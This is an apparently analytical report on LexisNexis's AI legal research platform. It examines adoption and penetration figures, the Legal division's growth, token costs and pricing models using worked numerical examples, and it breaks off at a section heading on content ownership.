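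In July 2026, Engstrom said that the number of institutions on the platform was probably growing slightly faster than the platform's share of revenue. Smaller customers joining later would produce that pattern. This is consistent with Walsh's statement in September 2025 that smaller firms were adopting faster, but neither man gave a breakdown by size. Walsh also said that over the previous 12 months, the number of people entitled to use Lexis+ AI had risen by 91 percent and the number actively using it by 92 percent, so the proportion of entitled people who were active barely changed.

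### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how AI products can make up 90 percent of a company's new sales while their penetration is much lower. The company starts with contracts worth 300 a year, none of them for AI products, and a third of them expire each year. The AI product accounts for 25 percent of renewals in the first year, 55 percent in the second and 75 percent in the third. The company also makes new sales worth 6 a year, and AI accounts for 50, 80 and 90 percent of these over the same three years. No customer leaves or pays more for AI.

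| Year | AI renewals | AI new sales | All AI contracts | All contracts | AI share of all contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 of 100 | 3.0 of 6 | 28.0 | 306 | 9% |
| 2 | 55 of 100 | 4.8 of 6 | 87.8 | 312 | 28% |
| 3 | 75 of 100 | 5.4 of 6 | 168.2 | 318 | 53% |

At the end of the third year, the company can truthfully announce that AI makes up 90 percent of its new sales and 75 percent of its renewals, while AI contracts are worth about 168 out of 318, or 53 percent. This share is lower because it includes contracts still running from the first two years, when fewer renewing customers chose AI.

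For this company, AI's share of renewals affects penetration far more than its share of new sales. Over the three years, new sales supply 13.2 of the 168.2 in AI contracts, or about 8 percent, and renewals supply the rest. If AI products had made up only half of new sales in the third year instead of 90 percent, penetration would have ended at 52 percent instead of 53. If they had made up half of that year's renewals instead of three quarters, penetration would have ended at 45 percent.

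A price increase also changes the share. If each customer that moves to AI at renewal pays 15 percent more, the AI contracts grow to about 191 and the total to about 341, so AI's share is 56 percent even though the same customers made the same choices as before. RELX's executives have repeatedly said that customers who upgrade spend more, by double-digit percentages, so the company's shares by value should be somewhat higher than the proportion of business that has switched.

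### Where LexisNexis probably stands

LexisNexis started faster than the invented company. AI made up a majority of its renewals within nine months of the launch, compared with a quarter in the example. The example can be fitted to RELX's statements if AI makes up 60 percent of renewals in the first year, 65 percent in the second and 75 percent in the third, and 60, 80 and 90 percent of new sales in those years. Penetration is then 21 percent after one year, close to the 20 percent that Engstrom reported, 43 percent after two years and 67 percent after three. It is about 61 percent at the time of the July call, about two and three-quarter years after the launch.

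Lexis+ offers another way to estimate penetration. If penetration rises in a straight line from 20 percent after one year to 80 percent after four, it passes 55 percent at the time of the July call, when Engstrom said the platform was continuing on the same curve. Neither method is precise, because the yearly renewal shares are guesses and the real curve for Lexis+ may not have been straight. The methods are also not independent, since both use the 20 percent figure. But penetration of 55 to 60 percent would fit everything RELX's executives have said.

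The 55 to 60 percent would be a share of the contracts that the platform is meant to replace, and the division also sells other products. Law firms and corporate legal departments provide 70 percent of the division's revenue. If they were the platform's only market, 55 to 60 percent of that market would be roughly 40 percent of the division's revenue. The true share could be higher, because LexisNexis also sells the platform to government bodies and law schools, or lower, because 16 percent of the division's revenue is transactional and does not come from subscriptions.

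Equal thirds are also a simplification, because an average term of three years could come from a mixture of short and long contracts. If half of the contract value were in one-year contracts and half in five-year contracts, 60 percent of it would expire each year, and the one-year customers would account for five sixths of renewals. RELX's "three quarters" would then mostly describe customers on short contracts. If those customers adopt AI faster than the rest, the estimate above is too high.

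The renewal figure will also become harder to interpret from late 2026, when customers who took Lexis+ AI on three-year contracts soon after its launch start reaching their first renewal on the AI platform. Most will probably stay, and each one that does will count as an AI renewal even though it isn't a new conversion. Suppose that half of the next expiring contracts, by value, are already on the platform and all of them stay, while 60 percent of the other half convert. AI would then make up 80 percent of renewals, up from 75. That share could keep rising for years even as the conversion rate among the remaining customers falls.

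### How the share can rise without more demand

The AI platform's share of new sales can rise because the platform sells more or because everything else sells less. The next table starts from a hypothetical year in which AI makes up 70 percent of new sales and shows three ways the share could reach 90 percent.

| Case | AI sales | Other sales | All new sales | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 70 | 30 | 100 | 70% |
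| The AI platform attracts more buyers | 135 | 15 | 150 | 90% |
| The whole market weakens | 54 | 6 | 60 | 90% |
| The company withdraws an older product | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90% |

In the first case, AI sales nearly double. In the second, total sales fall by 40 percent. AI sales fall by almost a quarter, and sales of the older products fall further. In the third, the company stops selling an older product that used to bring in 20, and total sales stay the same because that product's buyers take the AI platform, which is what remains.

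The evidence suggests that the second case does not apply to LexisNexis, though there is less of it than one might expect. RELX described the Legal division's new sales as "strong" in October 2025, February 2026 and July 2026. It has been more specific about its science division, saying in July and October 2025 that renewals and new sales there were "ahead of prior year". A company could call new sales "strong" if they were high but no longer growing. A large fall, like the one in the table, would be very hard to reconcile with that word or with Engstrom's claim that the new sales showed momentum.

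The third case does not fit either, because plain Lexis+ is still on sale. But discounts on the AI version could lead some customers to choose it over plain Lexis+, and a single percentage does not show how many bought it for the price and how many for the AI.

Cancellations can raise AI's share of renewals in a similar way. Suppose contracts worth 100 expire, and customers renew 60 on the AI platform, renew 20 on older products and cancel the remaining 20. AI then makes up 75 percent of renewals (60 of the 80 renewed) but only 60 percent of the expiring contracts. If customers who dislike the new platform or its price leave, the AI share rises because the calculation excludes them. RELX has described Legal's renewals as "strong" too, which suggests that losses are not on this scale. Engstrom did not give the proportion of customers who renewed, so readers cannot convert the three-quarters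 figure for renewals into a share of expiring contracts.

### Comparing AI shares between companies

RELX's competitors and its own other divisions publish different kinds of AI percentages. Thomson Reuters reports the share of its contract value that comes from products with generative AI, counting all contracts in force, old and new. The comparable LexisNexis figure is its AI platform's penetration, which was about 20 percent a year after launch and may now be between 55 and 60 percent. Comparing Thomson Reuters's figure with the 90 percent instead would make LexisNexis look much further ahead of Thomson Reuters than it is. The company in the invented example could report 53 percent by Thomson Reuters's kind of measure and 90 percent by Engstrom's in the same year.

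Thomson Reuters is no stricter than RELX about what counts as AI. It counts by product, so a research subscription with a built-in assistant presumably counts in full, as it does at LexisNexis. Both companies can raise their AI percentages by adding generative AI to a product that customers already have. If the percentage covers all existing contracts, the increase can be immediate and very large, because every subscriber to that product moves into the AI total on the day the company adds the feature. If it covers only new sales, it changes only as customers sign contracts.

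The definition of AI can matter more than anything else in these comparisons. On the February call, Engstrom described Risk as a "90% embedded machine-to-machine, AI enabled algorithm business". That AI is mostly machine learning that scores transactions and matches records, and some of it has been in use for close to 20 years. Engstrom said on the same call that generative AI adds little to such calculations. If the definition includes this older machine learning, 90 percent of Risk's whole revenue comes from AI, which puts Risk further along than Legal. Legal's AI share of revenue would also then be far above any estimate of the new platform's penetration.

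Young companies that sell only AI software avoid this problem, since everything they sell is an AI product. When Packer asked about Harvey and Legora in July, he cited their annual recurring revenue, the yearly dollar value of all their current subscriptions. The matching figure for LexisNexis would be the yearly value of all its contracts for Lexis+ with Protégé, though those contracts also cover the legal database. RELX has not published that figure, and nobody can derive it from the 90 percent without also knowing the size of the new sales and how many earlier contracts have moved to that product.

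## Whether AI sales explain the division's faster growth

On the July call, Engstrom told Webb that "higher value AI enabled tools" were the reason for the Legal division's faster growth. The division has grown faster each year since 2023, and RELX's executives say that customers who move to the AI platform spend more. But by a rough calculation, these upgrades contribute only one to three of the division's ten percentage points of growth. That could account for much of the acceleration since 2023, but probably not for the latest increase, from 9 percent to 10.

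### How a 7 percent rise in revenue becomes 10 percent growth

The Legal division's revenue rose 6.6 percent, from £900 million in the first half of 2025 to £959 million in the first half of 2026. RELX reported underlying growth of 10 percent for the same period. The figures differ because underlying growth excludes currency movements, print and changes in what RELX owns. Under the definition in RELX's *Results for the six months to 30 June 2025* (2025), a business that RELX buys is included in underlying growth starting twelve months after the purchase.

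Exchange rates account for most of the gap. RELX reports in pounds, but North America provides about two thirds of the Legal division's revenue. If an American firm pays $1.3 million in each of two half-years, the first payment is worth £1 million at $1.30 to the pound, the rate RELX used for the first half of 2025. If the pound then strengthens to $1.35, the second payment adds only £963,000 to RELX's revenue. At constant exchange rates, the division grew 9 percent.

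The remaining percentage point comes from what Luff called "minor portfolio effects", meaning businesses bought and sold. Underlying growth was higher than growth at constant exchange rates, so the division must have lost more revenue through disposals than it gained through acquisitions. Print does not affect this gap, because neither the £900 million nor the £959 million includes it.

Ten percent growth on £900 million would be £90 million, but revenue rose by only £59 million. Currency accounts for roughly £22 million of the difference and portfolio changes for roughly £9 million. Either estimate could be off by several million pounds, because RELX rounds its growth rates to whole percentages.

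*ii view* (Bowman, 2026), an article for the investment platform interactive investor, also attaches the underlying growth rate to reported revenue, as the Global Legal Post did. It says the whole group's "adjusted sales" rose 7 percent to £4.87 billion, but revenue was £4.741 billion a year earlier, so the rise was under 3 percent.

Underlying growth is still the best of these measures for judging the effect of AI, because it excludes exchange-rate changes, which don't reflect what lawyers want to buy. But growth accelerated by one percentage point on all three measures between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, from 6 to 7 percent in pounds, from 8 to 9 percent at constant exchange rates, and from 9 to 10 percent on the underlying measure.

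### The removal of print

In 2025 RELX moved print out of its divisions and began reporting it separately. Print had brought in £181 million in 2024, nearly a tenth of the Legal division's £1,899 million revenue. The table gives the division's underlying growth with and without print.

| Period | With print | Without print |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6% | Not restated |
| 2024 | 7% | About 8% |
| First half 2025 | 8% | 9% |
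| Full year 2025 | Not given | 9% |
| First half 2026 | Not given | 10% |

A company can raise its reported growth rate by removing a shrinking product. If it has £90 of electronic revenue growing at 8 percent and £10 of print revenue falling at 5 percent, its total revenue rises from £100 to £106.70, or about 7 percent. Without print, it reports 8 percent growth from the same electronic sales.

RELX estimated in its July 2025 release that the change in reporting basis added about one point to the Legal division's growth in 2024. The usual comparison of 7 percent growth in 2024 with 9 percent in 2025 therefore overstates the acceleration. On the July 2025 call, Luff told Steve Liechti of Deutsche Bank that the division would have grown 8 percent in the first half of 2025 on the old basis. He described the improvement as one point like for like and two points as reported, according to RELX's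 transcript.

Between 2024 and the first half of 2026, growth rose from 8 percent to 10 percent, an increase of about two percentage points rather than the three implied by the published figures. Because of rounding, the true increase could be nearly a point larger or smaller.

Lexis+ AI went on sale in late 2023, so it contributed almost nothing to that year's growth. If print reduced growth by about a point in 2023 as well, the division was already growing at about 7 percent before it had a generative AI product to sell.

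### "Fastest growth in its history"

In a July headline, Legal IT Insider called the division's growth the fastest in LexisNexis's history. It is the fastest in the series above. Adding print back would probably reduce the 2026 figure to about 9 percent, which is still higher than any of the others.

But LexisNexis has sold computerised legal research since the 1970s. A new service starts with almost no revenue and can double it in a year, so LexisNexis probably grew faster than 10 percent at some point in its early decades. RELX's restatement goes back only to 2024, so no published series on the current basis could support a claim about the company's whole history. On the July call, Engstrom said only that growth had "improved further". A headline claiming the fastest growth in recent years would be safer.

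### What customers pay when they upgrade

AI raised the division's growth only if customers who moved to the AI platform spent more than they would have without it, and if enough of them moved early enough to affect the whole division's revenue.

There is good evidence that customers are moving to the AI platform. It accounts for about three quarters of renewals by value, and has probably replaced more than half of the contracts it is meant to replace.

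The evidence on spending comes only from RELX. In July 2025, Engstrom said that customers who moved to Lexis+ AI were spending "double digit" percentages more, which the company had also reported the year before. In February 2026, he again said that these customers were spending more but gave no figure, according to RELX's *Full Year Results Webcast* (2026).

"Double digit" could mean anything from 10 to 99 percent. Engstrom prefers to call the increase a "spend uplift" rather than a price rise, because customers who upgrade also take on more tools. Some of the extra money therefore pays for additional products.

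It is also unclear what Engstrom compares the new spending with. Suppose a firm pays $100,000 a year and would have renewed at $104,000, but signs for the AI platform at $115,000 instead. Its spending rises 15 percent, but only $11,000 of the $15,000 increase comes from the upgrade. The customers who upgrade first may also be growing firms that would have spent more on any product. The executives' statements are good evidence that upgrading customers pay more, but weaker evidence that AI explains the whole increase.

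### How much growth the upgrades could supply

Like new sales, the extra spending takes time to show up in revenue, and with three-year contracts only some customers come up for renewal each year. In July 2025, Yang asked whether growth could reach 10 percent by the end of the year. Engstrom replied that this was not realistic, but that reaching it soon afterwards was "not impossible". Growth was 9 percent for the year and 10 percent in the following half-year. This is consistent with the delay he described, but other gradual improvements could have produced the same pattern.

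The next table shows how many percentage points upgrades could have added to the division's growth, assuming that the AI platform is replacing contracts worth 60 percent of the division's revenue. That share is between the half that Engstrom gave for Lexis+ AI in the United States and the 70 percent that comes from law firms and corporate legal departments. The estimates also assume that 21 percent of those contracts moved to the platform in 2024, 22 percent in 2025 and 24 percent in 2026, in line with the adoption estimate above, and that customers upgraded evenly through each year.

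| Extra spending caused by the upgrade | Points of growth, 2024 | Points of growth, 2025 | Points of growth, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 15% | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

In the 15 percent row, customers whose contracts make up about 12.6 percent of the division's revenue upgrade in 2024. A 15 percent increase on those contracts adds 1.9 percent to the division's revenue over a full year. About half of that increase arrives in 2024 and the rest in 2025, when the next group of customers also begins to upgrade.

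If the division grew about 7 percent in 2023, its growth rate has risen by about three percentage points since then. An uplift of 15 percent would explain about two of those points, but only a fifth of the division's total growth in 2026. Even with an uplift of 20 percent, more than seven points of that growth would have to come from other sources.

Some of those seven points may still come from AI, because the table covers only existing customers who upgrade. If AI contracts with new customers are worth 2 percent of revenue a year, they add nearly two more points before cancellations. But LexisNexis signed new customers before it had generative AI, and many of today's new customers would presumably have bought Lexis+ if nothing newer had existed. Only those who would not have signed without AI should count, and their number is unknown.

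The timing is harder to explain. The upgrades raise the growth rate by about a percentage point in 2024 and another in 2025. They raise it almost no further in 2026, because a similar amount of business moves each year, which only sustains the higher rate. Yet the division's growth rose by another point in the first half of 2026.

Rounding may account for part of that step, since growth of 9.4 percent is reported as 9 and 9.6 percent as 10. Customers may be paying larger uplifts now that the platform does more, and the strong new sales of 2025 may have begun to reach revenue. Customers who upgraded earlier may also be buying extras. Engstrom compared the AI platform with the move from print to electronic products. He said the company could not sell analytics to customers who still used books until it had moved them to an electronic platform. On this view, the upgrade itself brings in only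 the first part of the extra revenue. The split between upgrades and extras, which Dempsey asked about, therefore matters, but Engstrom did not give it.

### When new products replace old growth

The table also doesn't account for what customers would have bought if Lexis+ AI had never existed. If customers also paid more when they moved to Lexis+ from 2020 onwards, those moves were adding to growth before Lexis+ AI went on sale, and would have added less as fewer customers remained to move. Lexis+ AI may therefore have kept growth from falling as well as raising it. AI would then be more important to the division's current growth than the acceleration suggests, but some of the percentage points in the table would have replaced growth that previously came from Lexis+.

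In RELX's Risk division, for example, new products contributed more to growth in 2025, but total growth stayed at 8 percent. In February 2026, Ciaran Donnelly of Citi asked about the sources of that growth. Luff said that new products had supplied six of the eight percentage points in 2025 and older products two, compared with five and three in the previous couple of years. He suggested that new products might be replacing older ones slightly faster, but warned against reading much into such a small shift.

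He did not give the same split for Legal. If new products' contribution to Legal's growth had risen from three percentage points to six while older products' contribution stayed at four, new products would explain the whole acceleration. If older products' contribution had instead fallen from four points to one, Legal's growth rate would not have changed.

### Other explanations for the growth

Ordinary price rises could explain much of the growth that AI upgrades do not. Raising prices by the same percentage every year would not make growth accelerate, but raising them by a larger percentage than before would. If LexisNexis had raised its usual annual increase from 3 percent to 5 percent across all subscriptions, it would have added about 1.7 points to growth, nearly as much as the upgrades add in the 15 percent row. These percentages are hypothetical, and RELX does not divide the Legal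 division's growth into price and volume. The effects of price rises and AI upgrades may also be hard to separate, because a firm that would have resisted a 5 percent increase on an unchanged product may accept it now that the product includes an assistant.

The spread of older analytics may also explain the faster growth. In its July 2025 release, RELX attributed the division's improved growth to legal analytics and to a "shift in business mix" towards faster-growing products. Such a shift can raise growth even if no single product grows faster, but it works slowly. If analytics made up half of a division's revenue and grew 14 percent a year while everything else grew 4 percent, the division would grow 9 percent. The next year, analytics would make up about 52 percent of revenue, and growth would rise to only 9.2 percent. For growth to rise a whole percentage point in a year, some products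 would have to grow faster or many customers would have to switch products. The move to the AI platform could have that effect, but so could better sales of a tool such as Lex Machina, and RELX's phrase covers both.

Law firms have also been busy. On the July 2025 call, Henry Hayden of Rothschild & Co Redburn said demand in the legal industry seemed to have been strong through the first half of the year. Engstrom said this was "probably accurate", but thought the value of the new tools mattered much more to LexisNexis. He expected customers to keep adopting them whatever happened in the industry.

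Engstrom is probably right that demand has little immediate effect. A firm with a fixed three-year subscription pays the same whether its lawyers are busy or idle, and only 16 percent of the division's revenue comes from sources other than subscriptions. But a busy, profitable firm is likely to hire more lawyers and argue less about the price when its contract expires. In February 2026, Hayden also said that a structural rise in law firms' technology spending was supporting LexisNexis's growth. Such a rise would help sales of both AI products and other software, so the fact that AI sales and growth rose together does not show that either caused the other.

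### Growth outside law firms and companies

About 30 percent of the division's revenue comes from customers other than law firms and corporate legal departments. RELX describes growth in the other 70 percent only as "double-digit", both for 2025 and for the first half of 2026.

If the 70 percent grew by at least 10 percent in 2025, it supplied at least seven of the division's nine percentage points of growth, and growth from the remaining customers was no more than about 7 percent. Growth was therefore faster in the part of the business where Engstrom has described adoption of the AI platform as the main cause of growth. This is some of the better evidence for his explanation, although a busy legal industry would produce the same pattern.

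The 2026 figure is less helpful because "double-digit" could cover a change of several percentage points. If growth among law firms and companies was 10 percent in both periods, growth among other customers must have risen from about 7 percent to 10 percent, which would account for all of the division's latest increase in growth. If growth among law firms and companies rose from 10 percent to 12 percent, growth among other customers must have slowed to about 5 percent. LexisNexis also sells the AI platform to government bodies and law schools, so AI sales could also explain faster growth there.

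RELX does not publish how much more customers pay when they renew, either with or without moving to the AI platform. Those two figures would settle part of the question. If customers who did not move paid 7 percent more and those who did paid 15 percent more, the eight-point difference would be a reasonable first estimate of AI's effect at renewal, although the two groups might differ in size and wealth. If both groups paid 12 percent more, AI would have little to do with the increase.

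### The October 2026 update

RELX published its next figures on 22 October 2026 in its *Trading Update* (2026). Koopman (2026) reports in *Relx defies AI disruption fears as growth holds firm*, an article for the London business newspaper City AM, that the Legal division grew 10 percent over the first nine months of the year. The comparable figure a year earlier was 9 percent, according to RELX's *Trading Update* (2025).

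Koopman writes that sales rose 10 percent "as law firms increased their use of AI-powered research tools". The 10 percent is underlying growth and also covers government, academic and news customers. The two developments happened together, but the article has no figures showing how much of the growth came from AI.

The nine-month figure includes the six months RELX had already reported, so it indicates third-quarter growth only roughly. If RELX rounded both figures to the nearest percentage point and the three quarters were of similar size, third-quarter growth could have been anywhere from about 7.5 to 12.5 percent. The update is therefore consistent with continued acceleration, steady growth or a moderate slowdown.

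RELX left its full-year guidance unchanged, according to Quartr's *RELX Q3 2026 TU earnings summary* (2026), a machine-generated digest of the update. In July, Joe Barnet-Lamb of UBS had asked whether the Legal division's acceleration could last. Engstrom said the aim was still to grow faster, but told investors not to expect the growth rate to rise "every 6 or 12 months", because most of the revenue comes from subscriptions.

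## Subscription prices and the cost of running AI models

A law firm with a fixed subscription to Lexis+ with Protégé pays the same however many questions its lawyers ask the assistant. LexisNexis's costs rise with every question, because each one uses tokens. On the July call, Luff said tokens cost less than 1 percent of "our overall cost base". That is at most about £31 million for the whole of RELX in the half-year, and probably much less for LexisNexis. The company can easily afford this now, but longer AI tasks could multiply the bill while three-year contracts keep prices fixed.

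### Three ways to charge for legal AI

A seller of legal AI can charge for each user, charge a firm a fixed price, or charge for the tokens the firm uses. Suppose a firm of 100 lawyers would pay $120,000 in an ordinary year under any of these methods, and its tokens cost the seller $40,000. The token price is therefore three times the seller's cost. The table shows what happens if the lawyers' use quadruples, or if the firm hires 20 more lawyers who use the software as much as the others.

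| Pricing method | Ordinary year | Use quadruples | Firm hires 20 more lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per user | Firm pays $120,000; seller keeps $80,000 after tokens | Firm pays $120,000; seller loses $40,000 | Firm pays $144,000; seller keeps $96,000 |
| Fixed price for the firm | Firm pays $120,000; seller keeps $80,000 | Firm pays $120,000; seller loses $40,000 | Firm pays $120,000; seller keeps $72,000 |
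| By tokens | Firm pays $120,000; seller keeps $80,000 | Firm pays $480,000; seller keeps $320,000 | Firm pays $144,000; seller keeps $96,000 |

The seller bears the risk of heavy use under the first two methods, and the customer under the third. Grigoryan, the general counsel of a consultancy for law firms, argues in *When AI becomes a line on the client's bill* that a flat fee per user either overcharges light users or loses money on heavy ones.

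With a fixed price for the whole firm, the customer's main risk is paying for lawyers who never open the software. The law firm Porzio Bromberg & Newman wanted a generative AI tool for a handful of lawyers, and the vendor told it to pay for all 110 or get nothing, according to Law360's *Law Firms Push Back On AI Vendors' All-Or-Nothing Pricing*. (Law360 belongs to LexisNexis.)

A company that charges per user for AI software loses revenue if the software lets law firms manage with fewer lawyers. Daniel Kerven of J.P. Morgan raised this worry with Walsh in September 2025. Walsh said it was "not really a concern", because LexisNexis sells three-year subscriptions to whole organisations and bases the price on the value they get. That protects its revenue during a contract, but a firm that has shrunk by a fifth will surely ask for a lower price when it renews.

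Lexis once charged by usage, as Ken Crutchfield, a consultant who began his career as a LexisNexis intern, recounts in Above the Law (2026). In the 1980s the service introduced "Search Units", which measured the computing power a search used. Lawyers hated the system because they could not tell what a search would cost before they ran it, and the same search became more expensive as the database grew. In the early 1990s Lexis began offering multi-year packages with predictable prices, and Crutchfield expects token pricing to give way to predictable prices too.

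Crutchfield also points out that a seller with fixed revenue gains by using less computing power. A better search would save LexisNexis tokens without harming the customer. LexisNexis could also cut its costs by using a cheaper model that gives slightly worse answers, and a lawyer might not notice the difference. A fixed price therefore removes the risk of an unexpected bill but gives the customer a reason to check that the quality of the answers isn't falling.

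### Rivals move towards usage pricing

On 23 June 2026 Legora, one of the two young companies Packer asked about on the July call, began charging by usage for its most capable product, Agent Pro. A simpler agent remains available to all customers at no extra cost, according to Legora's *Introducing Consumption-Based Pricing*. The company says use of AI agents varies too much between people and firms for per-user pricing to work. Customers can set spending limits and see which project each charge came from. Bloomberg Law's *AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients* reports that Legora's chief executive, Max Junestrand, had said in March that charging by consumption or outcome would make sense for clients.

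Other firms have been slower to change. Law360's *Harvey Sticks With Seat-Based Pricing Amid Usage Debate* reports that Harvey is keeping its price per user, though Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Increases Token Use 14X in Just 6 Months* (2026) says the company is understood to be working on a new pricing model. The research firm Gartner predicts in *Legal AI Vendors Are Shifting to Consumption-Based Pricing Models* (2026) that consumption-based charges will make up more than 35 percent of corporate legal departments' net new technology spending with major vendors by 2028. It expects many vendors to combine a subscription with usage charges. Like Engstrom's 90 percent figure, the forecast covers only new spending.

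LexisNexis uses its fixed prices as a selling point. Fitzpatrick told Legal IT Insider in July that the company had no plans to charge by consumption and that customers "really like that". To illustrate the risk of consumption pricing, he described a customer who expected a $300,000 bill from another vendor and received one for $500,000. Fitzpatrick was a seller talking about a competitor, and he named neither the customer nor the vendor. The overrun might have come from a price rise, poor planning or lawyers finding the product more useful than expected.

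Some independent evidence suggests that such surprises happen. Carolino (2026) reports in *Clients pressure firm and in-house lawyers to adopt legal AI* that participants in a survey by DISCO, another legal software company, were unsure how to predict what legal AI would cost. Usage charges also have a benefit that Fitzpatrick left out. Lisa Mayo Haynes of the law firm Ballard Spahr said at a legal technology conference in August that they let a firm trace AI costs to a particular client, which a flat subscription does not (Engelland, 2026, *Ferraris for emails*, written for the Thomson Reuters research institute). LexisNexis's guide to passing on research costs suggests that its customers can already do some of this by dividing the subscription according to recorded use.

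LexisNexis may still decide to charge by consumption. Fitzpatrick said it had no need to do so "at this point". A year earlier, Walsh had said that charging for individual transactions was "certainly not off the table", since it could give customers faster access to new tools. When Berlin asked in July whether LexisNexis would need to charge for tokens as use grew, Luff explained why the cost was manageable but did not rule out such a charge.

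### What "less than 1 percent" means in pounds

RELX reported revenue of £4,871 million and adjusted operating profit of £1,727 million for the first half of 2026. The difference, £3,144 million, is a good approximation of its costs, and 1 percent of that is about £31 million. Luff said "less than" 1 percent, so the true figure is lower, but he did not say by how much.

It is less clear whether Luff meant the costs of RELX or only those of its Legal division. He was answering a question about Legal, but he is the group's chief financial officer and in the next sentence spoke of RELX's overall approach to costs, so "our overall cost base" most naturally means RELX's. Legal IT Insider, however, reported after speaking to Fitzpatrick that tokens were less than 1 percent of LexisNexis's costs. Legal's revenue of £959 million less its adjusted operating profit of £208 million leaves costs of £751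 million, so by that account token spending would be below only about £7.5 million.

| Reading of the statement | Costs in the half-year | Upper limit on token costs | As a share of Legal's costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of RELX's costs, all of it spent by Legal | £3,144m | About £31m | About 4% |
| 1% of Legal's own costs | £751m | About £7.5m | 1% |

Both could be true. The first row is an extreme case, because RELX's other divisions also sell products that run on language models, including LeapSpace, a research assistant for scientists. Legal's token bill is probably well below £31 million.

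Tokens are also only part of the cost of running generative AI. Walsh said the added cost consisted of language-model charges and cloud computing, and called the total "not really material". If LexisNexis runs some of its own legal models on rented servers, part of the expense may be recorded as cloud computing rather than tokens. Luff's figure leaves out the cost of engineers and editors as well.

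The low percentage does not show that LexisNexis uses tokens more efficiently than its rivals. RELX also pays for journals, trade shows, court records and thousands of technologists, so tokens would be a small share of its costs even if it used them wastefully. A young company that sells only AI software has few other costs, so tokens make up a larger share. Cost per question would be a fairer comparison, but Luff did not give that figure.

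### Why RELX expects the cost to stay manageable

Luff gave two reasons on the July call: LexisNexis chooses a model for each step, and it processes legal content in advance so that the models need fewer tokens. If a question requires ten court decisions of 10,000 tokens each, a model that reads them in full takes in 100,000 tokens. If the software finds the relevant passage in each decision, and the passages average 500 tokens, the model takes in 5,000. Fitzpatrick similarly said that the company's collection lets it get better results with smaller models.

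These savings are plausible, but rivals can make some of them too. Harvey's chief executive, Winston Weinberg, has also pointed to sending each task to a suitable model as a way to cut costs, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Legal AI Has A Growing Token Price Problem* (2026). LexisNexis's processed legal content is harder to copy. It helps most when a lawyer asks about the law and much less when the lawyer uploads thousands of a client's emails, which LexisNexis has not already processed.

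Falling prices have also helped. Walsh said in September 2025 that the average cost of a language-model transaction had dropped about 24 percent in twelve months. Over the same period, the number of active Lexis+ AI users rose 92 percent. If each user made the same number of requests as before, the total bill would have risen by about 46 percent (1.92 × 0.76 ≈ 1.46). This fits Luff's remark that token costs are going up.

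Revenue from the older database also helps LexisNexis absorb the cost of AI. In the earlier example, a firm pays $75,000 for the AI version instead of $60,000 for Lexis+, which leaves an extra $15,000 to cover tokens and other AI costs. If the firm's tokens cost $20,000, LexisNexis would earn less from the firm than before the upgrade, but the contract could still be very profitable. A company that sold only the assistant for $15,000 would lose money on the same usage.

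### What could make the cost rise

Agents are the biggest risk to these calculations. A chat model usually answers once, while an agent may read the same documents repeatedly, check its draft and start again. McBride (2026), a blogger on legal technology, gives a rough estimate, without a stated method, that an agent task uses 5 to 30 times as many tokens as a standard chat exchange. If a tenth of all requests became agent tasks that each used 20 times as many tokens, near the middle of that range, total use would nearly triple. The price of a token would have to fall by almost two thirds to keep the bill the same.

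Harvey's president, Gabe Pereyra, announced in July 2026 that the number of tokens the company's platform processed had risen fourteenfold in six months. Some of that increase presumably came from new customers, who also bring in revenue, and the announcement did not include costs. But a company with fixed-price contracts would be in financial trouble if its existing customers increased their use by anything close to that much.

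Artificial Lawyer reported in June that OpenAI and Anthropic were raising token prices for their latest models, and quoted the legal AI specialist Antti Innanen as saying, "The frontier is expensive, the baseline is getting cheaper." Walsh's 24 percent fall may not continue if LexisNexis needs the latest models to keep up with competitors. Fitzpatrick's promise to use whichever model gives the best answer could also become expensive, especially for legal work, where a small gain in accuracy can be worth a lot.

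Lawyers often choose an expensive model when they don't need one. According to Engelland, Mark Babcock of the law firm Barnes & Thornburg told the August conference that lawyers use "Ferraris to send emails" because they can't see what a request costs. Automatic model selection should prevent much of this at LexisNexis, but not when subscribers choose a general-purpose model themselves, as General AI allows.

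The present token budget per person is small. Walsh spoke of hundreds of thousands of Lexis+ AI users in 2025. If there are now 300,000 and Legal spends £7.5 million on tokens in a half-year, that is £25 (about $34) each. Another speaker at the conference, Johnny Wong of the law firm Littler, found that one PowerPoint presentation had cost $2 in usage charges. At that price, 17 presentations would use up one person's share for six months. If the half-year token bill were £31 million, each person's share would cover about 70. The $2 probably includes a vendor's profit, so LexisNexis might pay less for the same work.

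The next table shows how a larger bill would change Legal's profit margin if its revenue and other costs stayed as they were in the first half of 2026.

| Token bill | Margin if Legal now spends £7.5m | Margin if Legal now spends £31m |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 22% | 22% |
| Three times as large | 20% | 15% |
| Ten times as large | 15% | A loss |

If its bill for running AI models rose tenfold, LexisNexis could restrict the most expensive features, use cheaper models or charge more for new contracts. But a customer that signed a three-year contract in June 2026 keeps its agreed price until mid-2029. Fitzpatrick presented these contracts as protection for customers, but they also leave LexisNexis exposed to rising costs. Limits on use in the contracts would reduce that exposure, though neither he nor Luff mentioned any.

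### Legal's profit and margin

So far, the Legal division has become more profitable despite AI costs. Its underlying adjusted operating profit grew 13 percent in the first half of 2026, faster than its revenue. At constant exchange rates, profit grew 12 percent, according to AJ Bell's *Relx eyes year of strong growth as half-year profit and sales climb* (2026).

The division's profit of £208 million was 21.7 percent of its revenue. Luff said on the call that the margin had improved. If exchange rates affected profit as much as revenue, the 12 percent increase implies a profit of about £190 million for the first half of 2025. The margin would then have been about 21.1 percent, so it rose by roughly half a percentage point.

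RELX's August overview lists a Legal profit of £415 million on revenue of £1,806 million for 2025, a margin of 23 percent. The 2026 half-year margin looks worse than this only because Legal seems to earn a higher margin in the second half of the year. Walsh's figure of 35 percent, from September 2025, is a margin before depreciation and amortisation, which spread the cost of software and other long-lived assets over several years.

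Legal's revenue rose 10 percent and its profit 13 percent, so its underlying costs must have grown by roughly 9 percent. Luff credited part of the gap between revenue and cost growth across RELX to the company's own use of generative AI. Walsh had said in 2025 that such tools wrote about 30 percent of the Legal division's new code and made development 20 to 30 percent more productive. These savings could easily offset a growing token bill, so the higher margin shows that the division as a whole can afford its AI products at present, but not how much profit it makes on the assistant itself.

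## Whether owning legal content protects LexisNexis from AI rivals

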